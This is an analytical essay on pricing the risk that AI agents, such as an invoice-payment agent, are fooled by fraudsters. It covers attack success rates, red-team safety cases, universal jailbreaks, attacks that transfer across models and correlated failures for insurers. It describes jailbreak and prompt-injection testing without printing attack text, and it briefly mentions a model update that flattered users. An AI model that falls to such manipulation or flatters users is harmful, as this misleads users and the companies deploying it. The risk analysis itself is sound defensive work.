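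A new safeguard on the invoice agent, however, can change how often fraudsters attack, which methods they use, and whether they target another company instead. An analyst who enters the new attack success rate but leaves the 20 campaigns a year unchanged is assuming that the safeguard won't affect how often fraudsters attack.

### The weakest of five products

Suppose a red team tests five products and finds attack success rates of 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 15%. The average is 4%. If attackers divide 1,000 attempts evenly among the products, they succeed 40 times. If they direct all 1,000 at the weakest product, they succeed 150 times. This is adversarial selection, in which attackers choose the targets, methods and moments that benefit them most.

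Attackers' success rate depends on what they know. If half of them have found the weakest product and the other half choose at random, attackers succeed 9.5% of the time overall.

The average is also a poor guide to which product to fix. Reducing the 2% product's rate to zero would lower the average to 3.6%, but informed attackers would still succeed 15% of the time. Reducing the 15% product's rate to 1% would make them switch to the 2% product, so their success rate would fall from 15% to 2%.

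The average can also be too high. Suppose a success against one of the 1% products is worth $50,000, and a success against any of the others is worth $2,000. An attempt on the valuable product then earns $500 on average, compared with $300 for the 15% product. Informed thieves choose the valuable one and succeed 1% of the time, so an analyst who used the 4% average would expect four times as many thefts as would occur. The thieves would still take more money than the $176 per attempt they would earn by choosing at random.

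Attackers can choose among methods in the same way. If a red team gives ten methods equal time, and one works 40% of the time while the others never work, it will report an ASR of 4%. Fraudsters who know the one that works will succeed ten times as often.

### When the number of attacks depends on what they pay

The earlier estimates were 29% for fooling the invoice agent and 20% for then getting past the later controls, so 5.8% of campaigns succeed. The thief keeps an average of $40,000 from each success after the bank's recoveries, which makes the expected proceeds $2,320 per campaign.

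Suppose that nobody attempts a campaign for less than $1,000, and that each additional $66 of expected proceeds attracts one more campaign a year:

campaigns a year = (expected proceeds − $1,000) / $66

At $2,320, this gives the original 20 campaigns. The table shows what happens when the proceeds change.

| Change | Campaigns that succeed | Expected proceeds per campaign | Campaigns a year | Loss events a year | Loss events if campaigns stayed at 20 |
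|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | $2,320 | 20 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| A safeguard makes the agent half as easy to fool | 2.9% | $1,160 | 2.4 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| A lower payment limit halves what a thief keeps | 5.8% | $1,160 | 2.4 | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Somebody publishes a method that works twice as often | 11.6% | $4,640 | 55 | 6.4 | 2.32 |

The safeguard halves the campaign success rate and cuts the number of campaigns by 88%, because an attack is now barely worthwhile. Together, these reductions lower loss events by 94%. The lower payment limit also deters most of the fraudsters, but a red team would report no improvement because the limit doesn't affect the attack success rate. The published method doubles the success rate and multiplies loss events by 5.5.

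These results depend on an invented minimum of $1,000. If the number of campaigns were instead proportional to expected proceeds, loss events would be proportional to the square of the success rate. Halving the success rate would then reduce loss events by 75%, and doubling it would quadruple them.

Fraudsters also don't know the agent's ASR. They learn from their own failures and from one another, so a safeguard may take months to deter them. Some will defraud another company instead, and an insurer that covers both will save less than the table suggests.

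A published method can increase the number of attacks even if it works no better than existing ones. If it made each campaign $500 cheaper, the minimum would fall to $500 and the number of campaigns would rise to about 28, with no change in the ASR. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks accounts for this by scoring how easily an attacker could obtain a method and how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack. A method that is already public gets the highest score for ease of discovery, while one a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero. Both scores should help predict frequency, but the scale doesn't convert them into a number of attacks.

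### The dispute over terrorism risk

Specialists in terrorism had a similar argument long before companies used AI agents. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods that used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Srivastava's formula for AI misuse has the same three parts: the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the resulting damage.

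Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its parts and that defenders can't use its scores to divide a budget well. Cox preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. For the five products, this means comparing possible fixes by how often informed attackers would succeed after each one.

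Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended the standard approach in 2010. They saw "no fundamental difference" between judging the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster or an engineering failure. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers may react to the estimate. The estimate becomes wrong if they avoid the attacks that the defender ranks as most likely, and self-fulfilling if they're unsure what will work and copy the defender's list of the easiest attacks. A published table of attack success rates could have either effect.

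Attackers can also wait for a day when an attack is more likely to work. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time on days when a company is short of staff and 10% of the time on other days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Attackers who choose a day at random succeed 50% of the time, but those who wait for a short-staffed day succeed 90% of the time. Brown and Cox therefore argue that the probability of success has no definite value until the analyst specifies how attackers decide when to act.

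In their main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from each plan to 200,000. Under the standard analysis, the defender expects plan B and spends the whole budget defending against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work, and switches to plan A if it wouldn't. Defending only against plan B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the budget saves 576,000. The defender's best choice therefore depends on what the attacker can learn.

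A second example shows how past success rates can point to the wrong defence.

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Skilled and less skilled attackers both do nearly twice as well with method B, but method A looks about four times as dangerous overall because most of the skilled attackers used it. If the defender blocks method A and these attackers switch to method B, they will succeed more often than before. Red team results can mislead in the same way if the best testers all prefer one method. To avoid this, the team can assign methods to testers at random.

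Ezell and Collins (2011) defended the standard approach in *Letter to the Editor*. They argued, as quoted by Brown and Cox (2011) in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider facts only the terrorists have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but their examples don't show how often the formula misleads in practice.

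In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua object that most game-theoretic models assume each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Terrorists and governments both try to hide theirs. Adversarial risk analysis instead uses probability distributions to describe the defender's uncertainty about the attacker. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a set of aims and beliefs from these distributions and finds the best attack for someone who holds them. The estimated probability of an attack is the share of draws in which it is the best choice.

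They also criticise an earlier proposal to make the probability of each attack proportional to its expected value for the attacker. If success were worth the same against all five products, 75% of attempts under that rule would target the weakest product, and 11.6% of all attempts would succeed. An attacker who knew the success rates would always choose the weakest product and succeed 15% of the time.

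Adversarial risk analysis still needs information about attackers, and it assumes that they choose whatever they expect to benefit them most. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied several approaches to the screening of shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge how attackers would adapt, but concluded that methods that model the attacker's decision help break that judgement into parts. These methods also show how risk changes when the defender acts.

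The National Research Council accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise the analysis, but called multiplying them "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It said conditional probabilities could capture some of the dependence between the parts, but not how a choice that affects one part feeds back into the others. This approach seems right for the invoice agent too. The company can keep the three parts, provided it re-estimates the number of campaigns for every safeguard it considers.

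### From attackers' effort to annual risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. In this safety case, a red team measures how long attackers need to get past the safeguards. That time is more direct evidence of whether attackers will give up than the attack success rate is.

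Each red team member tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, which produces a curve relating time spent to the number of requests answered. The developer pays members for successes and doesn't let them hold shares in the company. When members would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty instead of banning their accounts, because a ban would interrupt the search for weaknesses. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get around account bans.

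The model that converts these curves into annual risk has the following inputs:

- a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the average damage from a successful one.
- f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers persist.
- p_none(t) is the chance of success after time t without the assistant, and p_pre(t) is the chance with an assistant that has no safeguards.
- Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per day if there were no safeguards.
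- E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

Only E(r) comes from the red team. The others come from specialists, who use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q. The chance of success with safeguards, p_post, follows from

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker with r answers has made the same progress as before, but it has taken E(r) longer. The annual risk in each case is

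a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The risk that the assistant adds is the result for p_post minus the result for p_none. (The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant contains p_pre, apparently by mistake.)

In an invented example, 20 people a year make an attempt. Of these, 80% give up after 60 days and the other 20% after 240 days. The safeguards add three days of delay to every day of useful work, so attackers get as much done in 240 days with safeguards as they would in 60 days without them.

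| Situation | Chance of success after 60 days | Chance of success after 240 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.056 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 2% | 0.112 |

If each success causes $100 million in damage, the assistant adds $66.4 million a year without safeguards and $5.6 million with them.

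Clymer and colleagues then simulate what would happen if the safeguards failed. The simulation starts attempts at random times and, on a chosen day, introduces a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate possible without safeguards. In the paper's example, the annual risk takes three months to exceed the developer's threshold.

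The developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing the risk approach that threshold. It keeps red teaming after release and pays outsiders who report jailbreaks so that it can notice in time. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

### Testing the safety case's assumptions

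Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the assumptions behind their risk formula are false, but say developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The assumption about the number of attempts is the hardest to make conservative. The risk model fixes this number in advance, and in the simulation, it doesn't change when a jailbreak is released.

That contradicts the payoff argument, because the jailbreak makes success more likely and saves attackers time. If the jailbreak also tripled the number of attempts in the invented example, the expected number of successes would eventually reach 2.16 a year instead of 0.72, and the risk might cross the threshold in less than three months. A developer could assume 60 attempts a year from the start, but this would overstate the risk while the safeguards held. A better approach would be to make the number of attempts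 depend on the chance of success. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on the safety case, expects more people to try to evade safeguards after a model's release.

The month allowed for a response begins only when the developer notices the problem. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that most leading developers exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some frustrated researchers will publish their methods, which criminals could use before the developer fixes the weakness.

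The safety case requires red team members to be more capable, on average, than individual novices. After release, though, one unusually capable person can find a jailbreak and share it with all the others. Continued red teaming helps only if the red team finds or hears of the method soon enough.

Other assumptions probably make the estimate too high. Red team members can start with the easiest requests, while real attackers need answers to particular questions. The formula can also make the risk too low, because it assumes that attackers never give up on getting past the safeguards. If the safeguards are strong enough, p_post falls below p_none, as if the assistant made attackers less capable. A sensible attacker would go back to a search engine, so an analyst shouldn't let p_post fall below p_none.

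The approach works best for harm that takes weeks or months to carry out. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem. Invoice fraud is one such threat, because a fraudster with a working method could receive a payment the same day, and a one-month response would be too late. The company could gain some time by holding every payment to a new bank account for several days.

### Selection by attackers and by customers

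An insurer that bases its prices on test scores also has to consider how its customers behave. Adverse selection means riskier customers are more eager to buy insurance at a given price. Moral hazard means customers take less care once they are insured. Either can occur without attackers, for example when the insured losses come from an agent's expensive mistakes.

| Problem | Who chooses | Effect on a price based on test scores |
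|---|---|---|
| Adversarial selection | Attackers choose targets and methods | The price is too low if the score averages over attacks that real attackers would avoid, or too high if the weakest systems aren't worth attacking |
| Adverse selection | Customers choose whether to buy | The price is too low because those who buy are riskier than others with the same score |
| Moral hazard | Insured customers choose how much care to take | The price is too low because the score describes the system before they relaxed their controls |

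Suppose a group of companies all have the same ASR, but half expect to lose $20,000 a year and the other half expect to lose $100,000 because more fraudsters target them. Each company knows which half it belongs to, but the insurer doesn't, so it charges everyone the average, $60,000. If companies will pay at most 50% more than their expected loss, the safer half won't pay more than $30,000, so they go without insurance. The insurer then loses an average of $40,000 a year on each remaining customer. A more accurate ASR wouldn't help, because the companies differ in how often fraudsters attack them.

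Customers may also choose which test results to submit. If the invoice agent's true ASR is 4% and its goals vary in difficulty as in the earlier Beta(0.2, 4.8) example, the lowest result from five separate red team exercises will average about 2.6%. The owners of weak agents have the most to gain from repeating a test until they get a good result. An insurer can require applicants to submit every result, or commission its own test.

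Moral hazard can also attract more attackers. Suppose the invoice company buys insurance and then stops phoning suppliers to confirm payments. The agent's ASR stays the same, but only the bank's screening is left, so the share of fraudulent payments that gets through rises from 20% to 50%. If fraudsters still ran 20 campaigns a year, loss events would rise from 1.16 to 2.9 a year. But each campaign now earns a fraudster $5,800 on average, which attracts about 73 campaigns under the earlier payoff formula and causes about 10.5 loss events.

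Brown and Cox feared that government-backed terrorism insurance could have the same effect, because poorly protected infrastructure is a more attractive target.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require regular red teaming and work with AI developers to monitor customers' controls. For the invoice company, the insurer would have to repeat the red team test and also check that someone is still making the phone calls. The test doesn't cover the calls, because they take place after the agent has released the payment.

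## Failures that strike many deployments at once

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year, whether or not the losses are related. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = $3.1 million

so the insurer can predict its costs fairly well. If one cause makes all 1,000 customers fail together, the standard deviation is

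1,000 × $1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99) = $99.5 million

The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for many insured losses that arise from one cause.

A small amount of shared risk is enough to cause trouble. The expected total is $10 million in every row of this table.

| Share of each customer's 1% risk that comes from a shared failure | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of paying more than $20 million | Chance of paying $1 billion |
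|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.1 million | 0.15% | Practically zero |
| A tenth | $31.5 million | 0.14% | 0.1% |
| All | $99.5 million | 1% | 1% |

An insurer that only checked its chance of paying more than $20 million would see almost no difference between the first two rows.

### The part of the risk that pooling leaves

Xu and colleagues, who proposed pricing each run of an agent from its trace, describe shared failures with a common-shock model. Each year is a shock year with probability q and a normal year otherwise, and every customer has the same kind of year. Customers' losses are independent within each kind of year, so those differences average out as the pool grows. The difference between normal and shock years doesn't, and the variance of the average loss per customer tends to

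q(1 − q) × (mean loss in a shock year − mean loss in a normal year)²

Suppose each invoice company expects to lose $52,000 in a normal year and $1 million in a shock year, and q is 2%. The standard deviation of the average loss can't fall below 0.14 × $948,000, or about $133,000, however many companies join the pool. Without shocks, it would be about $1,300 with 10,000 companies.

An analyst's uncertainty can have the same effect. The earlier simulation of the invoice agent used uncertain values for inputs such as the number of campaigns. If the true values are the same for every company, an error in those inputs affects every company's estimate. With the ranges in that simulation, the standard deviation of the average loss would stay above about $189,000 no matter how many companies were in the pool.

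Red team tests of separate customers can't reveal q. Each customer has a 1% chance of a loss in all three rows of the table above, so even perfect tests of each customer alone would give the same results for every row. The tests also probably take place in a normal year. Loss records narrow down q slowly, because even ten years without a shock are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a q as high as 26%.

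### How one cause reaches many customers

A faulty model update can change thousands of products overnight. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A similar change to a model that many invoice agents use could make all of them more likely to believe a fraudulent supplier.

A provider outage would mostly cause late payments, which attack success rates don't measure. Trout and colleagues note that agents also depend on shared software tools and on cloud computing, where three companies supply roughly 60% of the market. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. Many customers' risks can also change at once without any failure, such as when a provider retires an old model, a court widens liability, or a new model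 gives criminals new abilities.

Agents can also affect one another. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. The agents then treated their agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of their system. No such interaction has yet caused a catastrophic loss, but Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people worldwide study these failures full-time.

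### How concentrated the market is

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80% of deployments. They cite Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested substantially in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025).

Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* gave Anthropic 32% of business usage, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, based on a survey of about 150 technical decision-makers. a16z, another venture capital firm, put OpenAI first in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, with about 56% of spending. Both surveys describe a market with few large suppliers.

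Neither survey measures how much insured loss depends on each provider. In a16z's survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. A company that uses both might be able to switch providers during an outage, or it might use each model for a different job and have no backup.

Dependence between deployments can also be hidden, as when two customers buy agents from different software companies that both use the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), which discusses insurers' own use of AI, points out that using several vendors doesn't diversify the risk from a model they share.

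### Whether different models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

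Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, which could explain part of this agreement. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this effect by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored each pair of models' shared errors on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Choosing models that differ more may therefore reduce shared errors but doesn't remove them.

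AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At the average correlation of 0.77, combining all three models reduces random error about as much as combining 1.2 independent forecasters would. Some correlation is inevitable because an unexpected event surprises every forecaster, but the paper cites typical values of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

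All three studies concern ordinary questions, but an insurer of payment agents needs to know whether the same attacks work on different models. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 competition models and two others. Of the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

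*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar asymmetry. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 carried over to other models 82.5% of the time on average. In an earlier competition, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that models from the same provider tended to share weaknesses.

A single attacker can be the common cause of failures across many deployments. One participant in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

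These rates may overstate how easily attacks would spread between real companies. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. The reruns also placed every model in the same scenarios, while real companies give their agents different tools and instructions. Still, the asymmetry suggests that an insurer should worry most when an attack beats its best-defended customer. Spreading customers across providers should help more with outages and faulty updates than with such an attack.

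### What worries insurers

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It treats dependence on a few model providers as the only truly new problem for insurability. It quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but couldn't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a provider's mistake.

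Hurricanes also cause many claims at once, but insurers can identify the storm and measure its strength. Leung and colleagues point out that a model failure may have no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. They conclude that the risk of such failures doesn't meet three tests of insurability because losses aren't independent, there is no limit on the maximum loss, and customers wouldn't pay the necessary premium.

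The example of 1,000 customers shows why the premium is a problem. Suppose that keeping a dollar in reserve costs 8 cents a year (an invented figure). If losses are independent, a reserve of $20 million would nearly always be enough and would add $1,600 to each customer's premium. If all the customers have losses at once, the insurer needs $1 billion, which adds $80,000. The expected loss is $10,000 per customer in both cases.

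Leung and colleagues go too far in calling the maximum loss unbounded. Policy limits cap an insurer's loss, here at $1 billion, although the harm to victims can be larger. They also overstate the risk in saying that every customer of a failed model would face claims simultaneously, because a fault that affects only one kind of request would spare customers who never make such requests.

Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in insurance, are less worried about the present. They describe accumulation from AI as "currently low or manageable" because most deployments are narrow and the market is young, but they expect this to change quickly. For now, insurers rely on low policy limits and exclude failures of upstream models.

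Such exclusions are difficult to enforce. After a theft, someone must determine whether the model or the customer's own software was at fault, perhaps by rerunning the same inputs on the model alone, which is possible only if the customer kept detailed logs. An exclusion also leaves the customer with the loss. Leung and colleagues found that none of the products they examined publicly offers to cover losses that accumulate across many policyholders. They expect more exclusions and special limits to appear before reinsurance pools or a government backstop. They relied on public materials, so private contracts may differ.

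### What limits the damage

Two agents built on the same model can fail in very different ways because their instructions, tools and safeguards differ. Trout and colleagues add that each provider offers several model families with different weaknesses, and that most developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps during an outage, but it may be vulnerable to the same attack.

Fast repairs also limit how many companies an attack reaches. Suppose fraudsters with a new attack fool the agents at another 20 of the 1,000 companies each day. If the provider blocks the attack after five days, the fraudsters reach 100 companies, but if the provider takes 50 days, they reach all 1,000. A provider's fix can protect every customer that adopts it. Trout and colleagues say researchers have found and rapidly patched flaws in providers' models before the flaws caused a major loss. Frequent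 changes also make old flaws less likely to survive, though every update can introduce new ones.

Controls outside the model can stop an attack that fools every agent. If each company's phone calls and bank screening together stop 80% of fraudulent payments, the 100 companies reached in five days suffer about 20 thefts. But a control may also fail at many companies at once. If all the companies use one bank, and its screening misses this type of fraud entirely, only the phone calls remain. They miss 40% of fraudulent payments, so there would be about 40 thefts.

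### Testing for shared failures

To measure dependence, a red team can run the same attacks on test copies of several customers' agents, with each customer's consent, and count how often they fail together. Suppose that 200 attacks fool one company's agent 10 times and another's 8 times. If the failures were independent, the team would expect

200 × (10/200) × (8/200) = 0.4

joint failures. If it finds six, the two agents clearly share a weakness.

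With more agents, the team should count how many each attack fools. Suppose it runs 200 attacks on 50 agents and 400 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, an attack success rate of 4%. If failures were independent and every attack equally effective, only about one attack in 40,000 would fool ten or more agents. But five attacks might have fooled 40 agents each, which would account for half the successes. The overall rate would be 4% in either case, so the team needs the count for each attack to see whether some attacks fool most of the agents.

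Tieman and Markou remove the effect of questions that mislead most models because they want to know what particular pairs of models have in common. An insurer should leave the equivalent effect in, because it is worried about attacks that work on nearly every model.

The team should include attacks that have beaten the strongest agents and try each one several times. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when rerun on the same model, so a single try would miss some joint failures. The team also has to keep the attacks confidential, because a list of attacks that work on many companies would be valuable to criminals.

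Some shared failures require other tests. A company can disconnect its main provider to check that its backup works. Trout and colleagues also recommend chaos testing, in which testers introduce faults, for example by corrupting one agent's output to see whether the others contain the error or spread it. The insurer also needs a record of which model, cloud company and tools each customer uses, but Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks this across the market.

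Joint tests can estimate how many customers an attack would hit, but not how often someone will find such an attack. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says there are no loss data for estimating how extreme AI losses depend on each other, and suggests using cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases as a guide. An insurer can turn these into scenarios and add their losses to its ordinary estimate, after checking that the estimate doesn't already include them. The figures below, for 1,000 invoice companies, are invented.

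| Scenario | Companies affected | Extra loss per company | Total loss | Chance per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provider is unavailable for two days | 320 | $5,000 | $1.6 million | 20% | $320,000 |
| An update makes agents easier to fool | 250 | $50,000 | $12.5 million | 5% | $625,000 |
| An attack works on most models | 600 | $200,000 | $120 million | 1% | $1.2 million |

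Together the scenarios add about $2.1 million a year, or 4%, to the $52 million that the companies expect to lose in an ordinary year. But the attack alone would more than triple the loss in the year it happened. Its 1% probability is little more than a guess. If the probability were actually 3%, the expected annual loss would rise by another $2.4 million, and the insurer would still need $120 million in the year of the attack.

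## Using the estimate to price, compare and decide

The invoice company now has an expected annual loss of $123,000 and a loss exceedance curve. Both depend on inputs that could be wrong by a factor of four, so whether they are good enough depends on the decision the company is using them to make.

### Choosing between two safeguards

To rank two safeguards on the same system, the company needs only their relative effects. Suppose new instructions would halve the chance that a campaign fools the agent, from 29% to 14.5%, while a second phone call to the supplier would cut the share of fraudulent payments that get past the later controls from 20% to 8%. The instructions would leave 50% of the expected loss and the call would leave 40%, so the call is better whether there are 5 campaigns a year or 80. The call also gives fraudsters the lower chance of being paid, so their response wouldn't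 reverse the ranking.

The relative effects still have to be right. If the second call only reduced the share to 12%, the instructions would be the better choice.

Deciding whether to buy the call takes more evidence. If it costs $25,000 a year and removes 60% of the expected loss, it pays for itself only when that loss is above about $41,700. With the other inputs at their middle values, the expected loss is $13,000 at 5 campaigns a year and $52,000 at 20, so the decision depends on the number of campaigns, which is the input the company knows least about.

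### Setting a price

An insurer needs a calibrated mean, meaning predicted losses match actual losses on average across the customers who buy. It also needs a capital charge, the yearly cost of holding money for bad years.

Suppose the insurer covers up to $1 million of the company's losses a year, with no deductible. In the simulation, the average payout is about $113,000. The scenarios for shared failures add about $2,100 per customer. To survive the attack that works on most models, the insurer holds $120,000 per customer, which costs $9,600 at the earlier rate of 8 cents per dollar. If expenses and profit take 25% of the premium (also invented), the premium is

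($113,000 + $2,100 + $9,600) / (1 − 0.25) = about $166,000

If the insurer thought every customer could use up its limit in the same year, it would hold $1 million for each. The capital charge would rise to $80,000 and the premium to about $260,000. A company willing to pay 50% more than its average payout would accept the first price and refuse the second, although the red team's result is the same in both cases.

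### Clearing a catastrophic risk

A regulator deciding whether to allow a system that could cause a catastrophe needs an upper bound on the risk that holds under the worst plausible assumptions. Suppose the regulator will allow a chatbot only if the chance of an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1 in 10,000 a year. A red team runs 1,000 full campaigns against the safeguards, and none succeeds. The other inputs below are invented.

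| Input | Best guess | Worst plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year | 5 | 50 |
| Chance that one of them gets past the safeguards | 0.1% (Laplace's rule) | 0.3% (95% upper bound) |
| Chance that this person then carries out the attack | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of a catastrophe in a year | 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 670 |

The chatbot's estimate is well below the limit with the best guesses but 15 times the limit with the worst plausible values. If the other two inputs stayed at their worst plausible values, the red team would need to run about 15,000 campaigns without a success to bring the estimate down to the limit.

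Even that would not cover methods the team never thought of. In the earlier example, such methods raised the true success rate to at least 5%, which here would make the chance of a catastrophe at least 1 in 40 a year. Covering them would require evidence from outside the red team, such as proof that the model lacks the knowledge to help. The misuse safety case needs such evidence too. Combining several worst values also overstates the risk, so a regulator who insists on this standard will reject some safe systems.

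### How insurers could use test scores

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers treat scores from performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial" data, a substitute for the claims tables that don't yet exist. Their outline of a price is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin)

Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would benefit if insurers accepted test scores as evidence. The pricing section makes recommendations and doesn't report how insurers set prices now. The formula has no separate term for capital, which would matter little for the invoice company at $9,600 but a great deal at $80,000.

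The system factor stands for feature rating, in which an insurer adjusts the price for characteristics associated with higher or lower risk, even if it can't measure their exact effect. One such characteristic could be whether an agent follows what Trout and colleagues call the "rule of two", under which it should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The invoice agent breaks this rule because it reads strangers' documents, sees the company's accounts and sends money, so an insurer could charge more to cover it without running any attacks.

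Large adjustments have precedents. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. But an insurer that uses both test scores and features can easily count a safeguard twice. If a filter halves the measured probability of failure and also earns a 25% discount, the price falls by 62.5% while the expected loss falls by only 50%.

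Trout and colleagues also suggest a composite score for agents, similar to the one that American property insurers use to rate a town's fire protection. Srivastava rejects composite scores because strong evidence in one area could hide a lack of evidence in another. For the invoice agent, a low attack success rate could hide that nobody had tested the phone calls. A single score is convenient for a discount table, but an insurer should be able to see its parts.

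It isn't clear how much careful selection of customers would help. Trout and colleagues report that the best quarter of large American cyber insurers consistently pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market does, and credit this partly to better selection and loss control. However, they ranked the insurers by that same share, so a gap would appear even if the insurers differed only in luck. Their survey evidence from Germany is more useful. Cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, although businesses that buy insurance may already be more careful.

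### What insurers were doing in late 2026

Most insurers were still deciding whether to cover AI. Older policies often neither mention nor exclude it, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. It applies to general liability policies, which cover harm to other people.

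*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, is much more pessimistic than Trout and colleagues. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. It argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing from it, when they could offer cover to companies that meet safety conditions.

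Approval doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. AIG obtained the option to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so. The wording of exclusions can matter as much as their number. W.R. Berkley proposed a form that would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation could be enough to remove cover. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

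General liability insurance wouldn't replace money stolen from the invoice company anyway. CSIS notes that such losses require a separate crime policy, which most companies don't have.

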